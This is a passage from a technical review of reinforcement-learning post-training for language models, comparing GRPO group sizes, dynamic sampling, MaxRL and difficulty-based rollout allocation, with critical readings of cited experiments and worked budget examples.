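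These errors mostly cancel over many groups. If the learner doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, the average update per response is $(1 - 1/G)$ times the true gradient of the success rate. The factor arises because each response's own reward is part of the mean it is compared with. It is 0.875 for a group of 8 and 0.97 for a group of 32, so enlarging the group reduces the noise in the update but leaves its average direction alone. (Dividing by the standard deviation, or rewarding a group for its best response, does change what the model learns.)

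Enlarging the group had little effect on entropy in Skywork's runs. On a seven-billion-parameter model, with 64 prompts per step and no entropy control, He and colleagues compared groups of 4, 8 and 16, and entropy didn't collapse in any of the runs. Group size may have had little effect because a larger group only takes more samples from the same distribution, whereas raising the temperature changes the distribution itself.

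In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the baseline itself matters. They trained models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on one response per prompt. One version used the raw reward of 0 or 1. The other generated seven more responses per prompt and used them only to compute the first response's advantage. Test accuracy was up to 10 points higher with the advantage, though it made no difference for one of the six combinations of model and dataset.

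Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test with much larger groups, comparing groups of 64, groups of 256, and a version that computed advantages from 256 responses but trained on a random 64 of them. Training on all 256 worked best. The mixed version did no better than ordinary groups of 64, so a baseline from 64 responses is evidently precise enough. Cheng and colleagues credit broader exploration for the gain from training on all 256, but an update from 256 responses is also less noisy than one from 64, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

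### How often a group teaches nothing

A group is uninformative if all of its responses are right or all are wrong. For independent responses with a 0/1 reward, the probability is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 20% or 80% | 41% | 17% | 2.8% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 0.1% |
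| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 28% |

If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight contains no correct response with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. The chance that all eight are correct is negligible. With 32 responses, the share of uninformative groups drops to 19%.

The case for large groups on hard problems is weaker when the total number of responses is fixed, because one group of 32 uses as many responses as four groups of 8. Suppose a team can sample 32 responses for problems with a 5% success rate. Sampling all 32 for one problem gives an 81% chance of an informative group, meaning one with both correct and incorrect responses. Sampling eight for each of four problems gives 1.35 informative groups on average. The expected number of correct responses is 1.6 in both cases. With the larger group, fewer wrong responses are wasted on average, while the smaller groups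 spread the correct responses over more problems.

### Resampling uninformative groups

DAPO's *dynamic sampling* discards uninformative groups and samples new prompts until the batch is full. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, give the expected number of rollouts needed for each informative group:

$$\frac{G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

For a success rate of 5%, this comes to:

| Group size | Share of groups discarded | Rollouts per informative group | Correct responses in an informative group |
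|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 21.6 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 66% | 23.8 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 44% | 28.6 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 19% | 39.7 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 4% | 66.5 | 3.3 |

Sampling smaller groups wastes a larger share of responses, but it still takes fewer responses to get an informative group. Deng and colleagues point out that at a success rate of 10%, discarding uninformative groups multiplies the number of responses needed per informative group by 1.76 for groups of 8 and by 2.91 for groups of 4. That comes to an average of 14.0 responses for groups of 8 and 11.6 for groups of 4.

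Uninformative groups add nothing to the reward part of the update, so replacing them doesn't change its average direction. Dynamic sampling works like a larger batch whose size adjusts to keep the number of informative groups constant. However, the time per step is unpredictable, and steps become very slow when most of the problems are ones the model either always or never solves.

The Skywork team also trained only on informative groups, but did so to keep training stable. When a batch contains many uninformative groups, an entropy bonus or a drift penalty gains weight relative to the reward, which can make training unstable. Cheng and colleagues found that, on hard problems, excluding uninformative groups from these terms reduced the instability, but removing the terms altogether worked better.

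Discarding groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong can make the training log misleading. With a success rate of 5% and groups of eight, the remaining groups contain 15% correct responses on average. Accuracy logged after filtering would therefore be three times the real rate, which teams can avoid by logging it before filtering.

When rollouts take a lot of time or compute, it may be worth finding a way to learn from the uninformative groups. Deng and colleagues train robot policies, where each rollout is a simulated episode. They add a score of at most 0.2 for how cleanly the robot moved, based on measures such as how hard it hit other objects. The score is small enough that every success still outranks every failure, but two failures no longer get the same reward. On four manipulation tasks, policies trained this way reached target success rates with up to 56% fewer rollouts.

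When all eight rollouts in a group fail, the robot can learn only from differences in quality, so it learns to fail more gently. This helps only if moving more gently also makes success more likely. Deng and colleagues measure the correlation between quality and success across rollouts, but they assume that an update toward better quality doesn't make success less likely, because checking this reliably would take many batches. They also don't divide by the group's standard deviation, which would magnify tiny differences in quality, as it does with small length penalties.

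### Comparisons in which the number of responses grows

Many studies vary the group size and keep the number of prompts per step the same. Tan, Geng and colleagues (*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, 2025) trained seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses. For the same number of training problems, groups of 32 gave the lowest error on held-out problems, but those runs generated eight times as many responses as the runs with groups of 4. The result is useful to a team with few problems and plenty of compute, but it doesn't show that larger groups use compute efficiently.

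Xie and colleagues made a similar comparison with 32 prompts per step. They also tried keeping the group at eight and using 128 prompts. The table gives test accuracy on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and on the harder MATH dataset:

| Model and dataset | Trained on 1 response of 8 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 | Groups of 8, 128 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, GSM8K | 48% | 56% | 65% | 61% |
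| Llama 1B, GSM8K | 56% | 64% | 63% | 62% |
| OLMo 1B, GSM8K | 65% | 71% | 73% | 71% |
| Qwen 0.5B, MATH | 30% | 34% | 37% | 36% |
| Llama 1B, MATH | 31% | 33% | 37% | 36% |
| OLMo 1B, MATH | 19% | 21% | 23% | 22% |

Xie and colleagues report gains of 4 to 17 points from increasing the number of responses per prompt from 1 to 64. On GSM8K, though, Llama and OLMo made nearly all of their gains with the first eight responses. Going from 8 to 64 added about three points on average and required generating eight times as many responses. Only Qwen on GSM8K improved by much more than that. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so a difference of one or two points on it could easily be noise.

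In other tasks, much larger groups seem to help. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to detect content that breaks the company's policies, with groups of 8 to 128:

| Group size | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Second task | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

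Results on the second task barely improved with groups larger than 32. Results on the first task got much better up to groups of 64, but the group size may not be the reason. The Meta team doesn't say whether the total number of responses per update stayed the same. In a separate test on the first task, increasing the batch from 128 to 1,024 raised recall at 90% precision from 0.18 to 0.81. Going from groups of 8 to groups of 64 with the same number of prompts would also make the batch eight times as large, so most of the apparent benefit of larger groups could come from having more responses in each update.

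### Comparisons with a fixed budget

When Tan and colleagues plotted the same runs against compute instead of the number of training problems, groups of 32 responses were no longer always best. Larger groups did better than smaller ones only when the compute budget was large.

Xie and colleagues held the number of responses per step at 256 and tried every split from one prompt with 256 responses to 256 prompts with one each. Using 32 prompts with eight responses each was best or close to best for all six combinations of model and dataset. It raised test accuracy by 1 to 16 points compared with using 256 prompts with one response each.

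They also tried to get the benefit of a group of eight from fewer new responses. For each prompt, they stored the rewards of recent responses and included them in the baseline without training on those responses again. With one, two or four new responses per prompt, the learning curves matched those of ordinary groups of eight. They describe these runs as using 32 prompts per step, which would mean generating as few as one-eighth as many responses as with ordinary groups. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier table, where training on one response with a baseline from eight fresh ones lowered scores by 2 to 8 points. Perhaps the runs with fewer new responses used more prompts.

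Cheng and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an easy set of mathematics problems, which the model solved 30–60% of the time, and a hard set, which it solved at most 6.25% of the time. Group sizes ranged from 8 to 2,048, with 32 to 1,024 prompts per step. For each group size, they fitted a curve of validation accuracy against the total number of responses, then looked for the group size with the highest fitted accuracy at each total.

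With 32 prompts per step, small groups improved fastest but levelled off early, and larger groups overtook them as the budget grew. On the easy set, the best group size rose with the budget until it reached 512, and groups of 2,048 did no better. On the hard set, the best group size also rose with the budget but stopped rising sooner, and groups of 512 ended with lower accuracy than smaller ones.

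Cheng and colleagues explain that on a hard set, large groups use much of the budget on problems the model still can't solve. Smaller groups leave enough budget for more updates on the problems within its reach. The formula for uninformative groups might instead suggest using larger groups on a hard set.

The best group size also depends on what the team wants to improve. On the easy set, getting four out of four responses right took larger groups than getting at least one right. The reverse was true on the hard set. A team that cares about pass@k on hard problems should therefore use larger groups than one that cares about ordinary accuracy.

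It isn't obvious why a large budget should favour larger groups over more steps. For a single problem in a simplified model, Cheng and colleagues show that the remaining error after $t$ steps is of order

$$\frac{a}{Gt} + \frac{b}{t}$$

for constants $a$ and $b$. The first term depends only on the number of responses, while the second shrinks only with more steps, so many steps with small groups should win. They attribute the opposite result in practice to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. After training on the easy set with groups of 8, the model solved some problems almost every time and others almost never. With groups of 128 and the same compute, progress was more even.

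Larger groups also meant larger batches in this comparison, and Cheng and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The larger batch alone doesn't explain the benefit of larger groups, because adding prompts also enlarges the batch, and on the easy set the number of prompts changed validation reward by only 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for group size. On the hard set, the number of prompts changed it by 2.2% and group size by 3.1%, which is too close to say which setting matters more.

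The figure of 512 probably won't transfer to other setups. Cheng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes responses more alike, so a run at 1.0 might need fewer responses per prompt. With only 500 training problems, the best group size was never above 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting. At high budgets, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct also did better with larger groups than with groups of 8, but on easy problems their validation reward levelled off or fell at a group size of 128.

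With the total number of responses per step fixed, the best balance between prompts and responses per prompt depended on the number of training steps. On the easy set, short runs did better with more prompts, while long runs did better with more responses per prompt. Results on the hard set were irregular, although using too few prompts per step clearly hurt performance.

Xie and colleagues found a best group size of 8 and Cheng and colleagues found 512, but their budgets were very different. Xie and colleagues had only 256 responses per step, so using groups larger than 8 meant dropping below 32 prompts. Cheng and colleagues kept 32 prompts in their main comparison and had up to 65,536 responses per step. Both results fit a simple rule of including at least about 32 prompts per step, then using any additional budget for larger groups.

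### Training with 512 responses per prompt

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, used large groups to restart progress in a model that had stopped improving. NVIDIA had already trained this 1.5-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps with 16 responses per prompt. The team continued training in two ways, one with groups of 16 and the other with groups of 512:

| Group size | Added steps | Responses generated | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
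|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 4.4 million | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The last row is the main result, but it used almost twice as many responses as the longest run with groups of 16. The fairest comparison is between the rows with 10.4 and 11.2 million responses, where the larger groups scored 0.6 points higher on mathematics and code and 1.3 points higher on the puzzles. The run with larger groups also took 27% less time, partly because the hardware is more efficient when it generates many responses to one prompt. It generated 72 responses per second with groups of 512, compared with 37 with groups of 16.

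Even that comparison changes more than the group size. The run with groups of 512 used 128 prompts per step instead of 512, so each step trained on about 65,000 responses instead of 8,000, and the learning rate was higher to match. A run with 4,096 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt would have had the same batch size, so it would have shown whether the larger groups or the larger batch made the difference.

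BroRL reports that, at equal training time, sampling 512 responses per prompt scored an average of a third of a point higher than sampling 16 on more than 10,000 test problems. The difference is statistically significant, but the significance test accounts only for the choice of problems. Each setting had only one training run, so we don't know how much the result would vary between runs. BroRL tested no group size between 16 and 512, so groups of 64 might have worked as well as groups of 512.

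Increasing the group size from 16 to 512 raised the share of informative responses only from 41% to 62%. A group of 512 is uninformative at least half the time only if the model's success rate on the problem is below 0.14% or above 99.86%. Most of the other 38% must therefore have come from problems that the model almost never or almost always solved. Replacing those problems would probably have taken less compute than sampling each of them 512 times.

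The team's theoretical argument for large groups is that they are less likely to miss correct answers. An update can lower the probability of a token that wasn't sampled, even if that token would have been right, as in the earlier example of "Wait". A token with probability $p$ goes unsampled in a group of $G$ responses with probability $(1-p)^G$, so this happens less often in larger groups.

In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, the losses among correct tokens disappeared when the group was very large. But every group size got the same 1,000 updates, so the largest group size (51,200) used 12,800 times as many samples as the smallest (4). The simulation shows that larger groups make each update safer, but it didn't test whether they are the best use of a fixed number of samples.

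### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a team can generate 1,024,000 responses in total and 1,024 at a time, which allows 1,000 steps. It is considering an easy set of 6,000 problems that the model solves 45% of the time and a hard set of 5,000 that it solves 3% of the time. If every problem in a set is equally difficult, the formula gives these numbers of informative groups per step:

| Prompts × responses | Easy set | Hard set |
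|---|---|---|
| 128 × 8 | 127 | 28 |
| 64 × 16 | 64 | 25 |
| 32 × 32 | 32 | 20 |
| 16 × 64 | 16 | 14 |

On the easy set, the choice of group size depends on the length of the run, because almost every group is informative even with eight responses. With 1,000 steps available, the results from Cheng and colleagues support using larger groups, and 32 prompts with 32 responses each still give a reasonable variety of problems. If the team could run only 100 steps, 128 prompts with eight responses each would be the better choice.

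On the hard set, each step produces about 31 correct responses however the team divides the responses among prompts. Sampling 16 responses per prompt instead of 8 loses only three informative groups per step and compares each success with more failures. Sampling 32 would lose another five groups. The team should choose 64 prompts with 16 responses each, or 32 prompts with 32 responses each if it cares more about pass@k than about accuracy.

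The number of responses per prompt also affects how often the model sees each problem. With 64 prompts per step, the run goes through the hard set about 13 times, and with 128 prompts about 26 times. Tan and colleagues found no significant harm from repeating problems up to 25 times but clear overfitting at 100. A much smaller problem set would therefore be a reason to use larger groups or stop training earlier.

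Dynamic sampling won't yield more informative groups from the hard set, since the total would be about 24,700 either way. Filling each batch with 64 informative groups of 16 would take about 166 prompts and 2,655 responses per step, so the budget would run out after 386 steps. The team would choose between many small updates and fewer, steadier ones.

Removing impossible problems can help much more. An average success rate of 3% could mean that the model solves 60% of the problems 5% of the time and the rest never. The team can check this by sampling 64 responses to each of a few hundred problems. If all the problems were equally hard, 86% of those groups would be informative, compared with 58% if two-fifths were impossible. Removing the impossible problems would raise the number of informative groups per step from 21 to 36, with the same 64 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. The team should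 set aside the problems with no successes and test them again later, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all 64 attempts more than half the time.

Before committing the full budget, the team can try two group sizes on the easy set and compare them after the same number of responses. Suppose groups of 8 lead groups of 32 by 57% to 54% after 100,000 responses and by 60% to 59% after 200,000. These figures are invented, but Cheng and colleagues saw a lead shrink like this before larger groups overtook smaller ones. With 800,000 responses left, the team should choose groups of 32. If the two trials have different batch sizes, the team should scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, or the larger groups may look worse than they are.

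During the run, the team should log all-correct and all-wrong groups separately. If all-correct groups become common, the problems have become too easy for the model, and harder ones will help more than larger groups. If all-wrong groups become common, the team should check how many of those responses hit the length limit before deciding that the problems are too hard.

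## How the number of samples changes which successes are reinforced

In the comparisons so far, a larger group mostly gave a steadier estimate of the same update. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small change to the formula that makes the group size affect the objective as well. The method, MaxRL, divides by the number of correct responses in a group instead of the total number, so drawing more samples gives rare successes more weight.

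### Dividing by the number of successes

Take a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, and draw $N$ responses with 0/1 rewards $r_i$. Let $K$ be the number of correct responses. Write $S_i$ for the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, which is the direction that makes that response more likely. The plain policy gradient and MaxRL then differ only in their divisor:

$$\hat g_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i S_i \qquad\qquad \hat g_{\text{MaxRL}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i r_i S_i$$

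If no response is correct, the MaxRL update is zero.

For any $N$, the plain estimate averages to $\nabla p$, the gradient of the success rate, so more samples only reduce its noise.

MaxRL averages over correct responses, and the expected value of $S_i$ for a correct response is $\nabla p / p$. A group contains at least one correct response with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so the average update is

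$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p$$

A prompt with success rate $p$ receives a weight equal to the chance of at least one success in $N$ samples, divided by $p$. For $p = 0.01$ and $N = 8$, that chance is 7.7%, so the weight is 7.7. With 64 samples the weight is 47, and it approaches $1/p = 100$ as $N$ grows.

In that limit, training maximizes the average of $\log p$, which is the maximum-likelihood objective of ordinary supervised learning. Raising a success rate from 0.5% to 1% then counts as much as raising one from 50% to 100%, because both double the rate.

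The same weight connects MaxRL to pass@k. The gradient of pass@k is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$, and the weight is the sum of the geometric series $1 + (1-p) + \dots + (1-p)^{N-1}$. The average update is therefore

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}1 + \tfrac12 \nabla\,\text{pass@}2 + \dots + \tfrac1N \nabla\,\text{pass@}N$$

With one sample, only ordinary accuracy remains. Each further sample adds a term that depends more on rare successes.

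In practice, Tajwar and colleagues also subtract the group's mean reward, so the advantage is $(r_i - \bar r)/\bar r$, and they skip groups with no success. They prove that with these changes, $N$ samples give the weight that $N-1$ samples would give without them. At a 1% success rate and $N = 8$, the weight is 6.8 instead of 7.7.

The weights of several methods compare as follows:

| Method | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
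|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, any N | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, N = 8 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| MaxRL, N = 64 | 47 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Training for pass@16 alone | 13.8 | 3.3 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

In very large groups, GRPO weights each prompt by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so it favours very easy prompts as well as very hard ones. Training for pass@16 alone puts almost no weight on a prompt once the model solves it half the time, because 16 attempts then almost always include a success. MaxRL avoids this by including the pass@1 term, which keeps every weight at 1 or more.

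### A single success in a group

Suppose a GRPO group of $G$ responses contains one correct response. The mean reward is $1/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the correct response gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1 - 1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

This is 2.65 in a group of 8 and 7.94 in a group of 64. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation gives slightly lower values, such as the 3.75 reported earlier for a group of 16.)

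A larger group therefore seems to triple the reinforcement of a lone success. But the learner then averages over the group, which divides each response's contribution by $G$:

| Advantage formula | Advantage, G = 8 | After averaging | Advantage, G = 64 | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| GRPO, divided by standard deviation | 2.65 | 0.33 | 7.94 | 0.12 |
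| MaxRL, divided by mean | 7 | 0.88 | 63 | 0.98 |

After averaging over the group, a lone success in GRPO contributes less to the update in a group of 64 than in a group of 8. However, the larger group is about eight times as likely to contain a very rare success. Together, these effects give a very rare success an average weight of about $\sqrt{G-1}$ in GRPO, where $G$ is the group size. The weight is about 1 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and $G-1$ in MaxRL.

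The number of samples therefore also changes GRPO's objective, though more slowly than it changes MaxRL's. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, GRPO's weight rises from 2.6 with groups of 8 samples to 6.7 with groups of 64.

### Experiments with MaxRL

Image classification allows a direct check, because a classifier outputs the probability of the right label and supervised training maximizes the logarithm of that probability exactly. Tajwar and colleagues trained a classifier from scratch on ImageNet, treating each sampled label as a response. At first, about 0.1% of the sampled labels were right. The plain policy gradient made almost no progress, however many labels they sampled. GRPO improved with more samples but stayed below supervised training. MaxRL came close to supervised training with 1,024 or more samples per image.

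They then trained a three-million-parameter model to solve one million different mazes, sampling 4 to 128 responses per maze. MaxRL with 4 responses beat the plain policy gradient with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128, at every pass@k they measured. Extra data can't explain MaxRL's lead in these comparisons, since it used far fewer responses.

Another maze comparison and a run on GSM8K with a 360-million-parameter model included more methods. Every method used 128 responses per prompt. One of them, PKPO, trains directly for pass@k, here with $k = 16$.

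| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, MaxRL beat GRPO by about four points at pass@1 and 35 points at pass@1024. GRPO drove the success rates on most training problems toward 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them widely spread. But GRPO's accuracy peaked after about 10 passes through the problems, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30, so a comparison at 10 passes would favor GRPO.

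Tajwar and colleagues also varied MaxRL's group size on GSM8K. Increasing it from 1 response per problem to 128 raised pass@2048 by almost 30 points, with smaller gains at lower $k$. The theory predicts this pattern, but the run with 128 responses also generated 128 times as much training data, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the new objective and how much from the larger sample.

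The largest runs comparing MaxRL with GRPO trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics with 16 responses per prompt. MaxRL's pass@1 matched or beat GRPO's on four benchmarks. At high $k$, its pass@$k$ beat that of both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to identify correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to reach the same coverage. Needing fewer samples helps in tasks such as programming with good tests, but much less in a chatbot that answers once.

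In *SERA*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) repeated the GSM8K comparison with 16 responses per problem. The untrained model had a pass@256 of 84.4%. GRPO lowered it to 50.6% and MaxRL to 72.2%, so with this smaller group MaxRL reduced the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. PKPO raised pass@256 to 90.2%, but its pass@1 was only 19.9%, against 32.6% for MaxRL. The near-zero weights for half-solved problems would explain PKPO's low accuracy.

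### How much weight rare successes should get

MaxRL's theory treats maximum likelihood as the goal and a limited number of samples as an obstacle to reaching it. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, questions that goal. He places the objectives on a scale where a prompt's weight is $p^{-\gamma}$, so that $\gamma = 0$ is the plain policy gradient and $\gamma = 1$ is maximum likelihood. For each $\gamma$ and group size, he derives a multiplier for the average gradient of the correct responses. In a group of 32 with one success, the multipliers are:

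| γ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.03 | 0.20 | 1 | 4.3 |

GRPO's equivalent is 0.17, close to the value for $\gamma = 0.5$.

At $\gamma = 1$, the multiplier is 1 for any group that contains a success. A group with one correct response therefore moves the model about as strongly as a group with twenty, but the direction of its update depends on a single sample, which may be unrepresentative, a lucky guess, or an exploit of the grader. Zheng shows that the noise from differences between correct responses grows with the square of the multiplier divided by the number of successes.

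The best $\gamma$ therefore depends on the noise, the metric the team cares about, and how easily an update can raise each prompt's success rate. If an update barely raises the success rate on the hardest prompts, giving them most of the weight wastes the step. Zheng makes a mathematical argument and doesn't recommend one value for all runs.

He also warns that changing $\gamma$ changes the size of the update, so in a comparison at one learning rate, a method may do better because it takes larger steps rather than because its objective is better. Tajwar and colleagues tried eight learning rates on ImageNet but used a single one for all methods in the maze runs, so some of MaxRL's lead in the mazes could come from its larger updates.

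### Giving hard prompts more responses

A team can also give hard prompts more weight by sampling them more often. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) do this in *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* with a method called DARS. They start from the undivided advantage, whose absolute values in a group of $G$ responses add up to $2Gp(1-p)$, where $p$ is here the group's observed success rate. In a group of eight, this sum is 4 when four responses are correct and 1.75 when one is.

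DARS first samples a small group of responses to estimate each prompt's success rate, then samples more for prompts below 50%. Suppose one of the first eight responses is correct. One version of the rule adds enough responses to raise the sum of absolute advantages to 4, the sum for an evenly split group of eight. This takes 19 responses in total. The *hardness-weighted* version sets a higher target for harder prompts. Here the target is 7, which takes 32 responses in total.

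Without a cap, the hardness-weighted rule samples a number of responses for each prompt proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate. If the learner adds up the contributions of all responses, the prompt's weight is also proportional to $1/p$, as in maximum likelihood. But Yang and colleagues cap the number of responses at 32. With eight responses in the first stage, the rule reaches that cap at a success rate of 12.5%, so a prompt with a 1% success rate gets no more weight than one with a 12.5% success rate.

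Yang and colleagues argue that DARS is less noisy than MaxRL on hard prompts. In their formulas, the noise relative to the size of the update depends only on the number of responses. DARS is less noisy because it draws more responses, and a larger group would reduce MaxRL's noise in the same way.

They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Sampling rule | 1.5B, pass@1 | 1.5B, pass@128 | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@128 |
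|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 responses for every prompt | 49.6 | 79.6 | 55.3 | 81.4 |
| 32 responses for every prompt | 50.1 | 79.9 | 57.0 | 80.3 |
| Uneven, difficulty measured once before training | 50.3 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 81.1 |
| Hardness-weighted DARS | 50.0 | 82.1 | 57.3 | 83.5 |

DARS used an average of 24 responses per prompt on the smaller model and 20 on the larger, fewer than the 32 in the uniform groups. Its lead in pass@128 is probably overstated, because Yang and colleagues chose the DARS checkpoint with the best pass@128 among those that beat the baseline's pass@1, but chose the baseline checkpoints by pass@1 alone. The last three checkpoints of the smaller baseline averaged 80.8 on pass@128, which would cut the gap from 2.5 points to 1.3.

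SERA, the method of Chen and colleagues, combines uneven sampling with MaxRL. With $N$ responses, MaxRL applies only a fraction $1-(1-p)^{N-1}$ of a prompt's full maximum-likelihood gradient. For groups of 16, that fraction is 54% at a success rate of 5% and almost 100% at a rate of 50%. SERA makes the fractions roughly equal by choosing

$$N_q = 1 + \frac{c}{-\ln(1-p_q)}$$

for each prompt $q$, with $c$ set so that the counts add up to the original budget. If 32 responses cover one prompt at 50% and one at 5%, the easier prompt gets 3 and the harder one 29. Both fractions are then about 75%. The success rates come from earlier passes through the data, and SERA drops prompts that are unlikely to produce a mixed group.

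Uneven counts can introduce a second weighting by accident. If the learner averages over all responses in the batch, a prompt with 29 responses has almost ten times the influence of one with 3. The effect depends on the advantage formula and on how the code averages:

| Advantage | Responses at 50% / at 5% | Averaging | Weight of the 5% prompt relative to the 50% prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 16 / 16 | over all responses | 1 |
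| Undivided | 3 / 29 | within each prompt first | 1.4 |
| Undivided | 3 / 29 | over all responses | 14 |
| MaxRL | 16 / 16 | over all responses | 5.4 |
| MaxRL | 3 / 29 | within each prompt first | 10 |
| MaxRL | 3 / 29 | over all responses | 98 |

Maximum likelihood would give a ratio of 10. DARS relies on larger groups having more influence, so averaging within each prompt would nearly cancel its effect. MaxRL already favours hard prompts, so giving larger groups more influence would make difficulty count twice. SERA prevents this by multiplying each advantage by the ordinary group size divided by the number of samples drawn for that prompt.

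SERA raised pass@256 on GSM8K by 5.1 points and changed pass@1 by less than half a point, with the same number of training responses as MaxRL. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, pass@512 rose by 7.0 points on BeyondAIME, a set of hard contest problems, and by 6.7 points on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 6.7-point gain corresponds to two problems.

Allocating responses by difficulty also helps ordinary GRPO. Liao and colleagues rank problems by their average reward so far and move responses from easy problems to hard ones, keeping the total number of responses fixed. On AIME 2024, this reallocation accounted for 3.0 points of the 5.3-point gain mentioned earlier for their seven-billion-parameter model, and for 1.6 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Averaged over four benchmarks, the differences were below one point. By the third pass through the data, the reallocation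 had reduced the share of groups with no correct response by only about two percentage points, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from newly solved problems.

*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaRoll, a method that uses the results of earlier responses to choose which question to sample next. AdaRoll starts with no assumption about any question's success rate and updates its estimate after each response. A table computed before training gives the next question to sample for every combination of successes and failures. AdaRoll aims to make the smallest reward variance in the batch as large as possible, so that no question is left with identical rewards across its responses.

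Adding AdaRoll improved accuracy in all 42 comparisons across four models, four datasets and three variants of GRPO, with the same total number of responses. Most gains were between one and six points, and gains were larger on datasets with more varied difficulty. The results may be slightly overstated, because AdaRoll's aim was chosen from six candidates using accuracy on the same test sets.

The table limits AdaRoll to small sets of questions. Four questions and 16 responses allow about 735,000 combinations of results, while eight questions and 32 responses allow more than two trillion. A large batch would have to be split into small sets.

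Using earlier results to decide whether to sample a question again can also distort a group's success rate. Suppose a team samples each question until the model first answers correctly. If the model solves a question 10% of the time, the resulting groups would be 26% correct on average. SERA avoids this by fixing the number of samples for each question before sampling.

### Trying MaxRL on the hard set

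Suppose the team from the previous section trains on its hard problems, which the model solves 3% of the time, using 64 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. About 25 groups per step are then informative, and about 20 of those contain exactly one correct response. That response gets an advantage of 15 with MaxRL, 3.9 with GRPO, and 0.94 without division.

Those 20 responses largely determine the update, so the team should read a sample of them before switching to MaxRL. If many reach the right answer by guessing, the team should first improve the grading or use questions that are harder to guess. If the solutions are sound, it can compare MaxRL with its current formula at two learning rates each. It should measure both pass@1 and pass@k, and continue training past the point where results with the current formula level off.

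If MaxRL's updates vary too much from step to step, the team can use larger groups or a $\gamma$ below 1. Larger groups reduce the noise but also give the rarest successes more weight, so the team should then recheck the lone successes. If the team also varies the number of responses per prompt, it should log the sum of absolute advantages for each prompt after all averaging. If a few hard prompts account for most of the total, that suggests the code is counting difficulty twice.

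## When the deployed model is sampled differently

The settings discussed so far apply to rollouts and can be changed once training ends. During training, a higher temperature can be worth some wrong attempts because, as Zhuang and colleagues point out, even those provide a learning signal. That signal doesn't help a user who asks the deployed model once and gets a wrong answer.

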